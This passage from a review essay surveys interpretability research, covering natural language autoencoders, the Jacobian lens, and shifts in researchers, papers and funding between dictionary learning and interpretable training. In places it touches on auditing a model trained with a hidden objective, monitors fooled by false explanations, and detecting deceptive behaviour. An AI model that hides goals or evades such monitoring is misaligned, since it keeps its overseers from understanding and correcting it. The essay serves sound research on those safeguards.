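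The agents still failed in at least 85% of cases, and some of the conditions favoured the new tool. Both autoencoders were trained only on general text, but the natural language one started as a copy of the model being investigated, so its weights already contained traces of the hidden training. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the explanations mentioned particular biases but not the underlying motive. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

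### When a useful explanation is false

The explanations often contain false statements about the text the model is reading, and training does not make these rarer. For a passage on Korean history, one explanation named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Anthropic's researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more often true. They could check these claims against the text, but claims about what the model believes are much harder to check.

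Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training signal is the problem, because successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. The wrong king's name can still indicate that a passage is about Korean royal history. Anthropic's results fit this argument. Removing a false claim related to the passage hurt reconstruction more than removing an unrelated false claim, although removing true claims hurt it most.

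More training doesn't reliably solve this either. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the explanations revealed hidden knowledge, showed that a hint had misled the model, or exposed an unacknowledged fabrication. Results on every test improved early in training, but longer training could make some worse. So reconstruction error is an uncertain guide to usefulness here, as DeepMind had found with sparse autoencoders. The researchers got better results by using activations from several layers and positions, and they also reduced the number of false claims.

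*the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that these autoencoders fail by both standards because they don't reveal a mechanism and can falsely report the thoughts that a monitor is looking for. The first criticism is fair, but the second seems too strong as a judgment of their usefulness, because the explanations of Opus's language switching led researchers to faulty data that they could inspect for themselves.

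Compute is a further limit. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would need about 5 million tokens of explanation, and Anthropic considers longer transcripts impractical to read in full this way. Training an autoencoder for the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, not counting the first stage. Sparse autoencoders and probes need much less compute to run across large amounts of text.

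### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Shone and Dunlap used to read what neurons add, is much simpler. It estimates which words an intermediate activation makes more likely in the model's later output. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix directly to the activation, which amounts to assuming that the remaining layers do nothing (*U-Space*, 2026). The Jacobian lens instead approximates the average effect of those layers with a matrix J.

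A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the residual-stream vector h at some layer and token, and the outputs are the final-layer vectors at that token and later ones. Researchers average these tables over many tokens and prompts, then calculate:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the model's output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score that the softmax turns into a probability, and norm is the final normalisation step.

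Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the output vectors for "blue" and "Texas" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Halfway through, the model represents Texas as (3, 0), and later layers will mostly move this into the second number. On average, adding 1 to the first number at this point adds 0.2 to the first number of the final vector and 1 to the second. If we ignore normalisation and these are the only two words, the logit lens gives "blue" a probability of about 95%. The Jacobian lens first changes the vector to (0.6, 3), so it gives "Texas" a probability of about 92%.

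*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that averaging separates the model's general tendency to produce a word from the effect of one particular context. Averaging can also make the lens miss effects that depend on context. If a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the rest, the average effect is zero.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) work out which directions the lens favours. A direction's strength in J is the average size of its effect, multiplied by how steady the effect is across later tokens and by how consistent it is across contexts. Steadiness and consistency run from 0 to 1. A direction with an effect of 4 and 0.5 for both has a strength of 1, while one with an effect of 2 and 0.9 for both has a strength of 1.62. The lens should therefore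 be better at detecting a document's topic, which stays much the same from word to word, than something that changes quickly, such as the type of word. Experiments on a small transformer trained on artificial data supported the theory.

The lens also gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, found by multiplying the token's output vector by the transpose of J. Anthropic's researchers approximated activations as sums of a few of these directions. This resembles dictionary learning, except that the directions come from the model's own weights and are already labeled with words. The sums explained only a small part of the variance in the activations. Ostrow and colleagues prove that explained variance is a poor guide to whether a direction matters, since a direction that explains almost none of the variance can still have a strong and consistent effect on the output.

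Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the averaging. Their J++ lens sorts activations into groups, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard groups with poor readouts. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. Like the original, it uses one matrix per layer, so researchers can switch to it without changing the rest of their method.

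## How far people, papers and money moved

Announcements like Lindsey's describe what a team plans to do, which can differ from what it does. Google DeepMind's team, for example, released its largest set of sparse autoencoders after making research on them a lower priority. The best evidence would be how many people and how much computing power each laboratory gives each method, but laboratories don't publish either, so outsiders have to rely on papers, released tools, author lists and funding announcements. These suggest that interpretable training grew from very little into a small line of work without drawing many people away from dictionary learning. More of the new effort seems to have gone into methods that belong to neither strategy, such as probes, tools that turn activations into words, and the study of ordinary neurons.

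### Papers and released tools

No published count appears to follow work on sparse autoencoders, transcoders and interpretable language models from 2023 to 2026. The nearest thing is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey that sorts papers by research agenda. Its data list more papers on dictionary learning, which it calls sparse coding, than on any other way of studying a model's internals. These are five of its 14 agendas of that kind:

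| Agenda | Papers | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering (finding circuits) | 33 | 100–200 |
| Activation engineering (steering) | 15 | 20–100 |
| Monitoring concepts, for example with probes | 11 | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | 30–60 |

None of the 14 is for training models to be readable. The survey places Leo Gao and Dan Mossing under sparse coding, but both worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers that year, so the 44 papers may include some on interpretable training.

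The survey states that its writers are not specialists in most of these subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. Its staffing estimates are especially rough. They total between 384 and 934 people across all 14 agendas, whereas *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that only about 600 people worked on technical AI safety of every kind. The survey probably counts many researchers more than once. The 2025 analysis also estimates that the field had about 300 people in 2022. When a field doubles in three years, a method's share of researchers can fall even if none of them leave it.

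A count for one year can't show a trend, but researchers, including DeepMind's own, clearly kept building dictionaries after DeepMind's decision of March 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper dated six months after the decision, describes the new release as a response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs". Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team still hoped others would find such tools useful.

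The release was much bigger than the first Gemma Scope. It has 12 sparse autoencoders for every layer of ten models, four at each of three places in the layer. The largest Gemma 3 model has more than 50 layers, so each of its two versions has over 600 autoencoders, compared with just over 400 in the whole first release. The team also trained transcoders for every layer and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest model sizes. It used a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce feature absorption.

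Others released dictionaries too. In 2025, Hanna and colleagues published transcoders for the Qwen 3 models, with 163,840 features per transcoder, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* relies on them. In June 2026, members of Anthropic's Fellows Program described a new variant, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder, in the company's *Circuits Updates*. In October, Shabalin and Piotrowski released the transcoders they had trained to compare with neurons, even though the neurons had mostly done better. *Cross-Layer TopK* introduced a new transcoder design in November, 20 months after DeepMind's decision.

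The list for interpretable training is shorter, and nearly all of it dates from after October 2025. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published their weight-sparse paper that November and released the weights of all their sparse models along with the pruned circuits, so other researchers could study such models without paying to train them. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), published on February 23, describes a model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and the technical report by Madsen and colleagues came out in June. The list also includes a few smaller studies, such as the one on sparse activations in a model of children's stories. Interpretable training has grown, but two organisations produced its best-known models.

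Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers share and explore interpretability tools, gives a rough idea of what its users and partners were interested in. Its blog, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, announced these additions in 2026, leaving out a general software release in August:

| Month | Main additions |
|---|---|
| January | Gemma Scope 2, new circuit-tracing tools |
| April | Circuit tracing with attention, weight-sparse transformers |
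| May | Natural language autoencoders, more SAEs |
| June | A viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads, more SAEs |
| July | Jacobian lens |
| October | J++ lens |
| November | 8.6 million neurons from nine models |

Weight-sparse transformers appear once in the site's updates. SAEs or circuit tracing appear in every update up to June but in none of the later headlines, which are mostly about lenses and neurons. This is limited evidence, because one small site chose what to add, often in partnership with Anthropic or DeepMind, and its older dictionaries stayed available. But the order is consistent with the laboratories' own publications, and both there and on the site, most of what came after the dictionaries was not interpretable training.

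### People

Gao is the clearest case of a researcher moving from one strategy to the other. Gao was first author of OpenAI's main paper on autoencoders in 2024 and of its weight-sparse paper in 2025, and made the move without changing employers.

Mossing moved in the opposite direction. The weight-sparse paper lists OpenAI as the affiliation of all six authors, including Mossing. Six months later, Mossing was a co-author of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper on natural language autoencoders, which lists Anthropic as every author's affiliation. That method explains finished models without changing how they are trained. Neither paper gives a reason for the move, which may have had nothing to do with the merits of sparse weights.

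Subhash Kantamneni, another of the Anthropic paper's first authors, had led the 2025 study in which sparse autoencoders failed to improve on ordinary probes. Joshua Engels, that study's second author, later helped develop the probes that Google uses to monitor Gemini. Both researchers had produced some of the best evidence against one use of dictionaries before taking up other ways of reading finished models.

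Lee Sharkey has changed both employer and method. According to *Lee Sharkey*, a profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, he worked on sparse autoencoders at the startup Conjecture, then cofounded Apollo Research, and now leads a team at Goodfire that has developed parameter decomposition. The posts listed on his own page, also titled *Lee Sharkey*, show that he was still publishing on sparse autoencoders in August 2024, including a post arguing that their features are not the smallest units of a model. The first version of parameter decomposition followed in January 2025, while he was at Apollo, so he changed method before he moved to Goodfire. Parameter decomposition works on finished models, so this was not a move to interpretable training.

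Goodfire has recruited from the large laboratories and says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nick Cammarata, who wrote the essay on readable neurons, came from OpenAI. Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, led a research team at Google DeepMind. The company says he left because he believed that doing his life's work meant going "all in on Goodfire", which doesn't show whether he preferred dictionary learning or interpretable training.

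Many researchers changed methods without changing employers. János Kramár was an author of the Gemma Scope 2 paper in 2025 and the first author of the Gemini probe paper in 2026. Lindsey also changed direction while staying at Anthropic. Author lists over-represent prominent researchers and leave out staff whose work stays unpublished. They are good evidence that particular people changed direction, but a handful of cases can't establish how many did.

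### Investors

Goodfire raised $207 million in three rounds:

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Some of the other investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 15, 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Juniper Ventures |
| April 17, 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, South Park Commons |
| February 5, 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Lightspeed, Menlo, Salesforce Ventures, South Park Commons, Eric Schmidt |

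The stated purpose of Goodfire's funding changed between rounds. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, described a company making tools to help developers debug AI systems. In January 2025, Goodfire published open sparse autoencoders for two Llama models. Three months later, in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, it presented the second round as support for its research and its Ember service. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said then that mechanistic interpretability was "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable.

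Goodfire's emphasis had changed by its third round, which valued it at $1.25 billion. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company said it was beginning to put more energy into training, as part of what it calls intentional design, and gave scientific discovery equal prominence. Goodfire and the company Prima Mente had studied a model trained on epigenetic data (chemical marks on DNA that affect how genes work) and identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease.

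Lightspeed, Menlo and South Park Commons invested in all three of Goodfire's rounds, so they kept backing it through several changes of method. Their investment is better evidence of confidence in the company, or in interpretability as a business, than in any one technique. Even the money Goodfire spends on training doesn't fund interpretable training, because intentional design isn't meant to produce models with readable parts.

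Guide Labs is a clearer test because interpretable training is its whole business. It raised $9.3 million in a seed round led by Initialized Capital, with Y Combinator among the other investors. Goodfire has announced about 22 times as much funding, but its seed round was smaller than Guide Labs'. The difference therefore came from later rounds and doesn't show that investors had always preferred companies that study finished models.

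### Grants

Philanthropic funders have been more explicit about methods. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of AI safety, seven of them concerning model transparency, and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. In the section of *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) on finding features, Open Philanthropy asks for work that goes beyond sparse autoencoders, which it describes as the most widely studied approach at the time.

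The foundation did not use the call to steer that money towards interpretable training, though. It listed "more transparent architectures" as one of three areas with a high bar, and encouraged applicants who had a choice to pick something else. Here it was most interested in models that do more of their reasoning in ordinary language. Applicants didn't have to aim for a model that could compete with mainstream ones, but they did have to aim for one at least as good as the small Pythia models.

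Applying existing methods to realistic tasks was the only transparency area among Open Philanthropy's favourites. The foundation noted that researchers had found few cases in which interpretability did better than methods that ignore a model's internals. DeepMind's team took a similar position later in the year. The call does not divide the $40 million between areas, so it shows which areas the foundation preferred but not how much it spent on each.

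In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer them away from it. Successful methods had to outperform alternatives that don't need access to a model's weights. The organisation called supervised probing the best current way to detect deceptive behaviour, and said it would welcome negative results showing that ordinary fine-tuning beats steering based on interpretability.

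Schmidt Sciences named dictionary learning in its list of excluded work. Research on better training objectives for sparse autoencoders didn't qualify unless the researchers also tested whether the result improved monitoring or steering. Much of the work of 2024, when teams competed to reconstruct activations more accurately, would not have qualified. A sparse autoencoder that helped catch deception would still have been eligible, and presumably so would a model trained to be easier to monitor. The programme was a pilot, and Schmidt Sciences said it might invest much more if it saw signs of meaningful progress.

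### OpenAI and Goodfire

In November 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, the largest sum in this history and at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. The talks took place that summer, while OpenAI was investigating its own security breaches, and ended without a purchase. Under an agreement of November 16, Goodfire researchers are instead to work inside OpenAI.

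OpenAI's interest suggests that the ability to explain a model's behaviour had become valuable to a company with an urgent problem. It is much weaker evidence of which method OpenAI thought best, because Goodfire had by then worked with both dictionaries and competing methods. An agreement to bring in its researchers gives OpenAI access to people who know all of them.
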